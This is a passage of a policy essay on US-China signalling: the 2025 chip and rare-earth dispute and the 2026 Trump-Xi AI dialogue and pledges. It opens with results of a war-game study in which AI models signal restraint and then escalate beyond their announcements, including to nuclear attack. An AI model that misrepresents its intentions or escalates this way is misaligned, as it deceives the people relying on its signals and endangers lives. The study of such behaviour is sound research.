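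Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced 72% to 75% of the time, and Gemini did so 50% of the time. At low stakes, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but once a game reached the nuclear level, Claude usually went further than it had announced. Its opponents nevertheless rated its recent signals highly credible in 51% of assessments, against 21% for Gemini. An opponent that judged Claude by its average record would have trusted its signals too much at the nuclear level.

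In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 signalled restraint and showed it. Opponents learned to expect that it would not escalate, so its credibility did not deter them, and it lost all four of those games. GPT-5.2 also misread Claude. When Claude went further than it had announced, GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration" and did not consider that it might be deliberate.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a scenario had a deadline, and won six of its eight games. In one of those wins, a 12-turn game, Claude was far ahead on turn 11. Claude took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign that its "resolve may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then escalated to a strategic nuclear threat and won. In another game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear campaign on turn 19, when Gemini had predicted only conventional attacks.

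Payne treats these as cases in which a model identified the danger and still forecast restraint, but at least one of his examples is less clear. In a game about fear of a first strike, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might conceal a real attack, yet it predicted only a nuclear threat. That prediction was fairly close, because GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning. The simulation sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more violent one to represent accidents, and here it replaced the warning with all-out nuclear war, which ended the game.

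The deadline games still illustrate the limits of judging a rival by its reputation. GPT-5.2 had held back while it had time to recover, and Claude and Gemini predicted that it would keep doing so when it had none. American officials made a similar mistake in 1950, when they expected China not to act in October because it had not acted in August. Each deadline was part of a particular scenario, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time from that of the rest of the scenario. The win rates are also rough because there were so few games.

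## The chip and rare-earth dispute of 2025: a rule one side thought minor

On 29 September 2025 the US Department of Commerce extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of companies it had already blacklisted, and described this as closing a loophole. The Chinese government saw the rule as a breach of an understanding the two countries had reached in Madrid two weeks earlier. On 9 October it announced rare-earth controls that threatened factories around the world, and the next day President Donald Trump threatened new tariffs of 100%. By the end of October both governments had agreed to suspend their controls. American and Chinese officials explained most of these steps in public as they took them, so each side's stated intentions can be compared with how the other interpreted them.

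### What the two sides agreed in Madrid

Rare earths are 17 metals needed to make chips, electric vehicles and weapons, and China dominates their mining and processing. When Trump imposed triple-digit tariffs on Chinese goods in April 2025, China began restricting exports of seven of these metals, and some foreign companies had to halt production. The two countries agreed to a truce in Geneva in May. According to a New York Times article, *In China Truce on Tariffs and Rare Earths, National Security Controls Are Bargaining Chip* (2025), the Commerce Department announced the day after the truce that using AI chips made by the Chinese company Huawei anywhere in the world would violate American export controls. China then restricted rare earths again.

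American officials responded by restricting exports of chip-design software, jet-engine parts and other goods to get China to resume negotiations. Transport Topics' *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks* notes that none of these restrictions seemed intended to last. After that, Beijing had reason to treat any new American export control as a bargaining move, even if the officials who wrote it cared only about national security.

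Negotiators met in Madrid on 14 and 15 September. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said afterwards that the United States had not removed any existing measures but had agreed not to impose certain new ones. *Beijing calls for talks with Washington*, an issue of the Chinese policy newsletter Pekingnology, quoted him as saying that the Chinese had got "the promise of things that won't happen rather than taking things off". China Daily reported that Li Chenggang, China's chief trade negotiator, said China had raised serious concerns about the growing American sanctions lists.

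The two governments later described this bargain differently. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that the United States had promised lower tariffs in return for a free flow of rare earths, and Washington denied having promised to hold back export controls. Chinese officials said that the new American controls violated a consensus. *China goes on offense* (2025), by the consultancy Trivium China, is closer to the Chinese account. It reports that the United States had agreed to suspend planned trade measures and that China had agreed to speed up its rare-earth shipments. Bessent's words also fit the Chinese account better than they fit Greer's, but they leave unclear whether the bargain ruled out widening an existing blacklist.

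### The affiliates rule

The blacklist, called the entity list, names foreign companies that exporters may not supply with controlled American goods without a licence. The Commerce Department usually refuses to grant one. Until September 2025, a subsidiary that was not itself on the list could keep buying, even if a listed company owned it. The new rule, known as the affiliates rule or 50% rule, automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by one or more listed companies. The announcement from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025), called the old arrangement "a significant loophole".

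This was a reasonable description. Christopher Padilla, a former export-control official, told The New York Times that other American sanctions lists already worked this way, and that it made little sense to sanction a company but not the subsidiaries it controlled. The rule does not mention China, as Lipsky (2025) notes in *As the trade war resumes*, but many of the listed companies are Chinese. By one data firm's count, the rule raised the number of China-related parties under restriction from about 1,300 to more than 20,000. The law firm Gibson Dunn called the rule a "historic expansion" in *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls*.

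The rule also took effect at once. USCBC (2025), which represents American companies trading with China, complained that its members had to suspend deals while they tried to trace several layers of ownership. One version of the announcement gave the restrictions immediate effect, while another from the Bureau of Industry and Security said they would generally start 60 days after publication.

China's commerce ministry condemned the rule as "extremely egregious" about an hour after its release, according to Geopolitechs' *The Strange Timing and Far-Reaching Impact of the "50% Trade Blacklist Expanding Rule"*. The ministry also said that China would "take necessary measures" to protect its companies, and China Daily published this warning in English. Even so, the United States set out on 3 October how it would charge new port fees on Chinese ships, and on 8 October it added more Chinese companies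 to the entity list. The ministry counted 20 US measures against China in little more than 20 days, introduced "despite China's repeated dissuasion", according to Pekingnology's *MOFCOM's Q&A today on Bessent, Greer, APEC talks, Nexperia, etc* (2025).

### China's controls and Trump's threat

The controls of 9 October added five rare earths to the seven that China already restricted, along with the technology for mining, refining and recycling them and for making magnets. They also required licences for some foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. The foreign companies affected included producers of the most advanced chips. The Egmont Institute's *Hall of Mirrors* finds that Beijing had copied Washington's chip controls almost exactly, including a 50% ownership rule of its own.

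Beijing gave two descriptions of the controls. In a statement on 12 October, the commerce ministry called them a normal refinement of Chinese law that would keep rare earths out of weapons. It said they were not a ban, that exporters with civilian customers would get licences, and that the effect on supply chains would be very limited. In the same statement, it listed the American actions since Madrid and said they had severely harmed China's interests.

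American officials accepted neither description. Reuters' *Greer, Bessent blast China's rare earths curbs* (2025) reports that Greer called the controls a "global supply-chain power grab" and that Bessent said China had intended to act "all along". On 10 October Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff from 1 November and new export controls on critical software. Michigan Public's *Trump threatens 'massive' tariffs and cancelling meeting after China's rare earth curb* (2025) reports that he saw no reason to talk to China's president, Xi Jinping, whom he was due to meet at the end of the month. Two days later he wrote that Xi had "just had a bad moment" and that all would be fine.

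The two sides also disagree about whether China gave notice of the controls. Greer told Fox News that the Americans had learned of them from public sources and had asked for a call, which the Chinese put off. The commerce ministry said it had told the United States in advance through a channel for discussing export controls, partly to prevent misjudgements. Pekingnology's *Beijing, Washington had talks on trade "at the working level"* (2025) raises the possibility that American officials in that channel failed to tell Greer, in which case he and the ministry could both have been telling the truth. Neither government's statements give the date or wording of the notice.

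Most of these threats were set to take effect after a delay. China's controls on foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December, according to Mayer Brown (2025), and Trump's tariff on 1 November. Greer said openly that he expected China never to implement its controls. The affiliates rule, which Washington considered technical, had no such delay, so it left the least time to negotiate before it did harm.

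### The truce and its extensions

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China agreed to suspend its October controls for a year, and the United States agreed to suspend the affiliates rule for the same period. Both countries also paused their port fees, and the United States halved a 20% tariff it had imposed over Chinese exports of chemicals used to make fentanyl. The German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi Summit* (2025) describes the result as a return to the position before September.

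The suspensions were still in force in early December 2026, but neither government had repealed its controls. They were originally due to end after a year, on 10 November 2026. On 23 September, Bessent announced a two-month extension and said the two sides were exploring "a bigger deal", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). Both governments put the extension into effect on 9 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the American rule on hold through 10 January 2027, and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) gives the same date for China's controls.

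China has separately suspended until 27 January an older ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, as Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) found no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or technology. Each government can therefore bring back its controls by letting its suspension expire.

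### Whether Washington misjudged its own rule

The dispute looks like an honest misreading if American officials did not realize how the rule would appear in Beijing, and some evidence suggests they did not. According to Trivium China, the Americans saw their actions after Madrid as small adjustments to measures they had already taken or announced. People familiar with the matter told The New York Times that the Commerce Department had presented the rule to colleagues as a correction, and that Treasury officials were surprised by its eventual impact. These reports of what officials thought come from unnamed sources who had reason to make a damaging decision look like an accident.

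The documented events make the mistake harder to excuse. The Huawei announcement in May had already shown that the United States could lose access to Chinese rare earths if it issued an export-control notice just after a truce. In Madrid, Li had complained about the sanctions lists. After the rule came out, China's commerce ministry gave ten days' public warning that China would respond, though it did not say how. Washington had been told accurately what China intended and went ahead, as it had after China's warning over Korea in 1950.

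Some American officials also knew before the release that the rule could be severe. China's commerce ministry cited Dutch court documents about Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. According to the ministry, the documents show that American officials had discussed the rule with the Dutch government and urged it to replace the company's Chinese chief executive so that Nexperia could avoid the restrictions. The Dutch government then took control of the company, and China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories.

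China may have misread the United States as well. Lipsky suggests that Beijing may have expected Trump to hold back because he had spent the summer praising Xi. But Lipsky himself guesses that the Chinese were watching a US Supreme Court case that could take away Trump's power to impose such tariffs. Each side regarded its own controls as defensive and the other's as proof of bad faith, as in Jervis's spiral model.

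### A government that did not speak with one voice

Officials who made conflicting promises may all have been sincere. While the affiliates rule was still a draft, the research firm Rhodium Group wrote that the administration was following two chip policies at once. One was to contain China's technology, and the Commerce Department had drafted the rule for that purpose. The other was to trade controls for concessions. The National Security Council would normally have reconciled the two, but it had lost much of its influence after the administration fired several of its officials. When Bessent promised in Madrid that the government would not take certain steps, the Commerce Department was about to take one of them.

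The confusion was mutual. The day before the Busan meeting, Trump said he would talk to Xi about selling China a more powerful AI chip from the American company Nvidia. White House officials and members of Congress objected, and the chip was not part of the deal.

At least one Chinese observer doubted at the time that Trump's advisers had planned the measures as a strategy. A well-connected commentator who writes as Chairman Rabbit, translated by Pekingnology, thought it far more plausible that "technocrats" had pushed the measures through by habit while Trump paid no attention, though he admitted that he had only indirect evidence. The commerce ministry nevertheless addressed its complaints to "the U.S." as a single actor.

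A divided government can send false signals by breaking promises it means to keep. Suppose, using invented figures, that Beijing initially puts the chance that the White House means to keep a promise at 80%. An insincere White House would break it 90% of the time, while a sincere one in full control of its agencies would break it only 5% of the time, by accident. After a breach, Beijing should lower its estimate of sincerity to 18%. But if the agencies are so poorly coordinated that even a sincere White House would break the promise 40% of the time, the estimate should fall only to 64%. If Beijing overlooks the poor coordination, it will conclude that the White House is probably insincere when the breach is more likely to be the result of disorder.

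However, understanding the division would not give Beijing much more reason to trust the next promise. With the second set of figures, the probability of another breach is still 58%. An uncoordinated rule hurts Chinese companies as much as a deliberate one, and retaliation may be the quickest way to make a president coordinate his agencies. So Beijing could have fully agreed with Chairman Rabbit and still imposed the same controls.

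American officials also looked for divisions on the Chinese side. On 15 October Bessent said that Li had turned up in Washington uninvited in August and threatened that China would "unleash chaos on the global system" if the port fees went ahead. The ministry said this seriously distorted the facts and that Li had conveyed China's concerns. Bloomberg Law's *Bessent Calls China Trade Negotiator 'Unhinged' Wolf Warrior* (2025) reported that Bessent also suggested Li may have "gone rogue". This fits badly with his claim on the same day that China had meant to act all along. If Beijing had a plan by August, Li was probably conveying it. The threat, if Li made it, was also conditional on the port fees, which Washington went ahead with.

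### Whether China only needed an occasion

Greer said that the Chinese were using American actions as "a pretext" because they wanted economic control. The size and detail of the October controls give this some support, because ten days is a short time to write a worldwide licensing system with its own thresholds for advanced chips. Trivium China, which thought that the affiliates rule had genuinely angered Beijing, also called it a "convenient pretext" for controls that would have come eventually. Chinese officials visiting Washington that month said both that China wanted a long-term mechanism and that it was responding to American provocations, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg Law for *China Officials Try to Ease Global Concern Over Rare Earth Curbs* (2025).

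China also had reasons to act soon. The Pentagon had just invested $400 million in MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer, and the Egmont Institute argues that China's hold on the market could weaken faster than Beijing expects. A government hoping to exploit that hold would have wanted to act before alternatives appeared, and preferably before a summit.

On 9 October the Wall Street Journal went further, citing people familiar with Chinese decision-making to call the controls a calculated power play to win the removal of tariffs and technology controls. Pekingnology objects that readers can't tell whether such sources are in the Chinese government, and that the ministry's long statement contained no such demands. Their absence proves little, since a government can seek concessions without listing them in public. Pekingnology's better objection is that if Beijing simply wanted leverage,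 it is odd that it waited until Washington had issued a string of new measures.

Preparing controls is also weak evidence of a decision to use them. A government that fears foreign controls will draft its own in case it needs them, even if it hopes not to use them. The affiliates rule had been in draft for months, so by Greer's reasoning China could call the supposed loophole a pretext too.

China's behaviour at Busan is better evidence. On 18 October, Trivium China predicted that China would not reverse its new export-control regime and that an American demand for a rollback would end the talks. Twelve days later China suspended the October controls in a deal that also suspended the affiliates rule, and over a year later they remain suspended. A government that had been waiting for an excuse to impose them permanently would probably have kept more of them. But China kept the legal texts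 and its earlier controls, and other governments now know what it could do.

Disunity within the American government best explains the rule's timing, and China's earlier preparation best explains the severity of its reply. Honest misreading explains less than the American accounts imply. American officials may well have underestimated the rule's importance, but they received enough warnings to correct the error before 9 October. It is not clear that anyone with the authority to stop the rule was considering it together with the Madrid promise.

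### What each side concluded about the other

On the day of the truce, the German Marshall Fund predicted that the Chinese would conclude "their strategy of escalating to de-escalate worked". Levin (2026), in *America Has Lost Its Leverage Over China*, reports that they did conclude this. In her account, Chinese strategists had argued early in 2025 that disrupting trade would hurt the United States more than China, and Chinese officials saw the American search for a way out as proof. She argues that Beijing gained an effective veto over American export controls. Padilla made the narrower point that earlier administrations had refused to discuss export controls in trade talks, and that those controls had now become "a tradable item".

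China's escalation undid the affiliates rule within a month, but it achieved very little if the Journal's sources were right that China wanted all tariffs and technology controls removed. Fortune (2025) reported that some on Wall Street thought at the time that Beijing had overplayed its hand. China's rare-earth controls also alarmed governments outside the dispute. Japan's finance minister urged the G7 group of rich democracies to respond together, and Bessent warned that the world would have to "decouple" from an unreliable supplier.

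The Americans could likewise conclude that their threat had worked, since China had suspended its controls three weeks after Trump threatened his tariff. Before the truce, Trivium China found that each side believed it had the upper hand. Washington thought China's economy was too weak for a long fight, while Beijing thought rare earths were a stronger weapon than chips. Because both sides retreated at once, the truce didn't properly test either belief, and each government could credit its own threat for the other's retreat.

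Later events suggest that both sides were cautious. In June 2026 the Pentagon added some of China's biggest companies to a list of firms it accuses of helping the Chinese military. China responded by restricting exports to MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which ended a lull of several months in such measures. But Treasury & Risk (2026) called the restrictions mostly symbolic, because both companies had already largely stopped buying from China. Beijing kept answering each American measure, but did so without endangering the truce.

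Levin fears that China's new confidence may lead it to test American resolve over Taiwan and advanced technology. An American official was already seeing such tests in the spring, according to The Standard's *White House quiet as China ramps up trade leverage*, and interpreted new Chinese rules against foreign companies as a way of finding out how badly Washington wanted to keep the truce. But the evidence from 2025 covers only a small part of resolve, this administration's willingness to give up one export rule to keep American factories supplied. That evidence is useful for predicting the next quarrel over an export rule, but much less useful for predicting what the United States would do about an attack on Taiwan or a Chinese lead in superintelligence.

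### The H20 chip and the remark that spoiled a concession

In April 2025 Trump banned sales to China of Nvidia's H20, an AI chip that the company had weakened to comply with export controls. In July he allowed them again, which The Japan Times (2025) called a dramatic reversal. China had requested such a concession for years, but the United States got little goodwill in return. Washington later arranged to take 15% of the revenue from the sales.

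Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the decision on CNBC against American critics who thought the sale would help a rival. He said that the United States was not selling China its best chips, nor its second or third best, and that it wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported in August that some senior Chinese leaders found the remarks insulting, and that regulators then looked for ways to discourage Chinese companies from buying the chip.

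The evidence for that motive comes from unnamed sources, but Chinese officials did act against the purchases. By late September, China's internet regulator had again told companies not to buy Nvidia chips, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*. Customs officers also stepped up inspections of chip imports, at first to make sure Chinese AI companies weren't ordering chips such as the H20.

Beijing might have done the same if Lutnick had said nothing, because it wants its companies to use Chinese chips. His words may have mattered mainly because he said the concession was meant to keep China dependent, and less because they wounded Chinese pride. A Chinese official who had taken the sale as a friendly gesture would have been right to reconsider after hearing him.

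## The Trump-Xi summits of 2026: warmth, AI pledges and new chip rules

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and they expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Their governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. After Shenzhen, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Over the same months, Washington kept adding restrictions on Chinese AI, including a rule, released three days before the Shenzhen meeting, to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips abroad. No public evidence shows that either government has misread the other, but each has had reason to wonder whether to give more weight to the warmth or to the restrictions.

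### Beijing in May: an agreement to talk

An analysis from Fudan University (2026) sets the Beijing visit against an American memorandum alleging that Chinese developers had distilled US models, that is, trained their own models on the outputs of American ones. There was also pressure for tighter chip controls. The leaders met anyway, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry announced on 19 May that they had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI. The ministry's spokesman said the dialogue was meant to promote AI's development and improve its governance. Bessent described a narrower purpose, according to Semafor, saying the talks would look for "best practices" to keep nonstate actors from obtaining powerful models.

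The wider accounts of the visit also differ. The White House (2026) reported in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* that the two countries agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase Xi has used ever since. Liu (2026) compares the two governments' accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and finds "a mutually useful ambiguity", in which Washington advertises deals and Beijing advertises a doctrine. Fox News noted that the White House left Taiwan out of its account of the meeting. China's foreign ministry called Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries and warned of "clashes" if it was handled badly.

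The AI talks took four months to begin. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described them as the first of Trump's presidency. Officials from the two countries had met once before, in Geneva in May 2024, but that meeting produced no joint statement or specific project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

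### Washington in September: two texts compared

American and Chinese negotiators discussed AI at trade talks the weekend before Xi's state visit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. After the summit each government published its own text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both.

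| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such agreement |

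"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so an "SI incident" could involve an ordinary model rather than a superintelligent one. The Chinese government kept writing "AI", and so did Xi's officials when they reported his words in Shenzhen. The two texts otherwise commit the governments to nearly the same things. Xi may just not have objected to Trump's term, and the White House may have recorded his politeness as agreement. The name matters little, but politeness could also be mistaken for agreement on a more important point.

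Both texts also leave the channel undefined. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough for it, or what each side would have to tell the other. A laboratory losing control of a model might count, as might criminals using one in a cyberattack. If Washington reported only the first kind and Beijing only the second, each could conclude that the other was hiding something.

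Outside AI, both governments recorded their agreement that Iran should not have nuclear weapons and that nobody should charge tolls on international waterways. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the summit also covered North Korea, but Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) does not include it. Xinhua's list includes a promise by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

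Each side also took positions that the other did not adopt. Xi said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI and "not guard against each other", according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Taken literally, this would rule out chip controls. Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

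### Shenzhen in November: a pledge in one record

On 10 November Bessent said in New York that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

The 19 November meeting was conspicuously warm. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) reports that Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, and that they briefly hugged. Trump told Xi that "as long as you and I are in charge" the two countries would never have a problem.

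The next day Bessent told CNBC what Trump and Xi had agreed on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him giving three versions in one interview. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The first version is the broadest and would cover a drone choosing a target, while the other two might not. None specifies what the human must do, so an officer who approves a list of targets in seconds could satisfy all three.

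The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains no pledge on military decisions. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". He had said almost the same in September. His remarks are compatible with the pledge Bessent described, and Xi may well have agreed to that pledge in conversation. But a Chinese general who read only his own government's account would find no new limit on what he could build. By late November, neither side had explained how the pledge would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

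The evidence for an agreement on "guardrails" is even weaker. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, reports that the leaders agreed to "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Xinhua's account does not use the phrase "minimum guardrails". BigGo Finance also reported that the leaders had agreed to maintain the trade truce, but Reuters reported two days later that the truce's fate would probably be decided in Miami.

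### The restrictions that came between the summits

In late May, soon after the Beijing summit, Washington moved to close a loophole that let the overseas units of Chinese companies obtain chips. China's commerce ministry urged Washington to "correct its erroneous practices" but made no threats (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 4 June 2026). In October Washington ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, and the ministry protested again (People's Daily Online, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026).

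In August, by contrast, China responded to new US restrictions on Chinese goods ranging from cotton to drones by tightening its own export controls on drone parts, blacklisting several American organizations and opening an investigation into imported office equipment, all on the same day. Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026) presented this response as proof of China's determination. The retaliation came only seven weeks before Xi's state visit, so an approaching summit does not always restrain Beijing.

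### What the November rule requires

Chinese companies cannot freely import Nvidia's best chips, but until November they could legally rent them by the hour from data centres in countries such as Thailand and Malaysia. The Commerce Department issued a rule restricting this on 16 November. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) explains that an overseas data centre now needs an American licence if it supplies a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence, or they may lose access to future chips. The requirement does not apply to systems used by online retailers and social media companies.

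The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that they will be diverted to China. American companies with data centres in those countries are exempt, although exporters must report the sales. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the rule makes it harder for chip factories to treat designs from unapproved companies as outside the export controls. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met.

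Domestic politics may explain the timing. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, was under scrutiny for possible diversion of chips to China, though it says it complies with the law. According to Bessent, the Commerce Department had refused to blacklist the company when four other agencies wanted to.

In 2025 the Commerce Department drafted the affiliates rule while Bessent's Treasury was negotiating with China. This time the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Bessent, who had spoken of preventing misunderstandings on 10 November, therefore led one of the two bodies behind the rule issued six days later. Beijing could hardly attribute it to technocrats following routine.

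### How Beijing answered

China objected the next day. Its foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), and promised unspecified "necessary steps". The commerce ministry asked for consultations. It also threatened countermeasures if the United States insisted "on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Two days later Xi received Trump warmly, and as far as press reports show, China had not carried out the threat by early December.

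China left the trigger for its threat unclear, so it can wait without admitting that it was bluffing. The United States arguably met the condition on 19 November, when the rule took effect. But Beijing could also say that the condition is met only when Washington refuses a licence or cuts off a data centre. Even counted from 19 November, the 90 days run out on 17 February 2027, more than a month after the trade truce expires on 10 January.

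Both ministries also said that the rule went against what the two leaders had agreed. No published text from the summits contains a promise to leave chip controls alone. Trump may have said something in private, or Beijing may hold that "strategic stability" and "not guard against each other" cover such rules. If Beijing sincerely believes this, the two governments disagree about what they agreed to, as they did after Madrid in 2025. The claim could also be a debating point, since the ministries lose nothing by accusing the United States of breaking its word.

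### Whether Beijing might expect looser controls

A Chinese official could reasonably argue that the controls would loosen. The 2025 truce had suspended one American export rule, and Washington now licenses sales of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than the H20. The trade negotiators were also running the AI talks, and after the Beijing summit Fudan University inferred from this that the talks would cover export controls. On his way to Asia, Trump said his cabinet was split between a side that wanted to be friendly with China and a side that wanted "a blowup", and he called both views acceptable.

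Trump's warmth adds little to that case. He wanted China to buy more American farm products after his party's losses in the midterm elections, and he had seen how rare-earth controls could hurt American factories. He would have had reason to praise Xi whether he planned to loosen, keep or tighten chip controls. April Glaspie's friendliness in Baghdad in 1990 was similarly poor evidence of what Washington would do about Kuwait.

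Chinese commentators do not seem to have made this mistake. Asia Times (2026) reports that before the September summit, state media and commentators expected Washington to tighten its controls further and thought the Americans wanted AI talks because they feared losing the race. The second view may be a different misjudgement, since a government can want a channel for accidents even when it is ahead. State media also have reason to describe a rival's diplomacy as weakness, so these articles are only modest evidence of what Xi's advisers believe. Anyone in Beijing who had hoped for looser controls had good reason to reconsider on 16 November.

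### Whether Washington might take restraint for acceptance

American officials could make the opposite mistake by concluding from China's mild response that it will put up with the rule. They have some grounds for that conclusion. China responded to the loophole closure in May and the October ban only with words, at least in the statements it published at the time, but retaliated within days or weeks over other goods. Bessent also said after Shenzhen that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips. A government that wants its companies to stop depending on Nvidia may not much mind losing access to rented Nvidia chips.

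But a China that meant to retaliate also had reasons to wait. It was hosting a regional summit that week, another meeting with Trump was a month away, and the deadline for data centres was three months away. Suppose, using invented figures, that American officials start with a 50% estimate of retaliation, and that a China determined to retaliate would have a 70% chance of waiting beyond early December. Silence until then should lower their estimate only to 41%. If they wrongly assume that the chance of waiting is just 20%, they will lower it to 17%.

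There is no sign that they have made this error. Bessent said that remote access had been "curtailed" and that he was approaching the relationship from "a very realistic point of view", but he did not claim that China had accepted the rule. That claim would become both tempting and better founded in the spring if data centres had begun to lose their licences and Beijing had still done nothing.

### What the pledges cost

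Most of the AI pledges are cheap talk.

| Pledge | Who recorded it | Kind of signal | Evidence of implementation by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government talks on AI | Both | Cheap talk, with a small installment cost in officials' time | Exchanges at the September trade talks; no press report that the November exchange took place |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both | Cheap talk until it works; costly afterwards if states report their own failures | Agreed in principle; no public rules on its use |
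| Sharing of testing methods | United States (Bessent) | Cheap talk until one side reveals something useful | None reported |
| Humans involved in military decisions | United States (Bessent) | Cheap talk | None; no published text or means of checking |
| AI under human control | China (Xi) | Cheap talk | None; a general principle |

The channel could become the most informative item. A government that used it to report a dangerous failure in one of its own laboratories would be admitting a weakness to its rival, which an insincere partner would rather avoid. The military pledge, as it stands, cannot become informative in this way. A state could break it inside its own command system with almost no penalty, because the other would be unlikely to see. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment was just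 as hard to verify, but it concerned a much more definite decision.

The remote-access rule was riskier for Washington than any of these pledges. It threatens sales by American chip companies and risks another round of Chinese retaliation, so it is better evidence than the hug that Washington will sacrifice something to limit China's computing power. Beijing should still discount this evidence somewhat, because after the Huang scandal, an administration with little interest in chip controls might have issued the same rule to protect itself from Congress.

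### The case for the channels, and what they leave out

Even non-binding talk can help with AI accidents, since neither side wants one that the other mistakes for an attack. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before one happens. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) made a similar point about the September summit, which produced no breakthrough but set up working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. China's interest in the subject also seems to be more than courtesy to Trump. According to the newsletter aisafetychina, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, called for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks in February, three months before the Beijing summit.

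Specialists disagree about whether such talks can continue alongside chip controls. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes a modest exchange between technical experts that leaves out export controls. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant, who thinks that publicly accusing China of relying on loopholes and theft will make safety talks harder. It also reports that the journalist Sebastian Mallaby would consider loosening the controls in return for a safety pact. If American officials plan to leave export controls out and Chinese officials expect the agenda that Fudan University described, each side may think the other is negotiating in bad faith.

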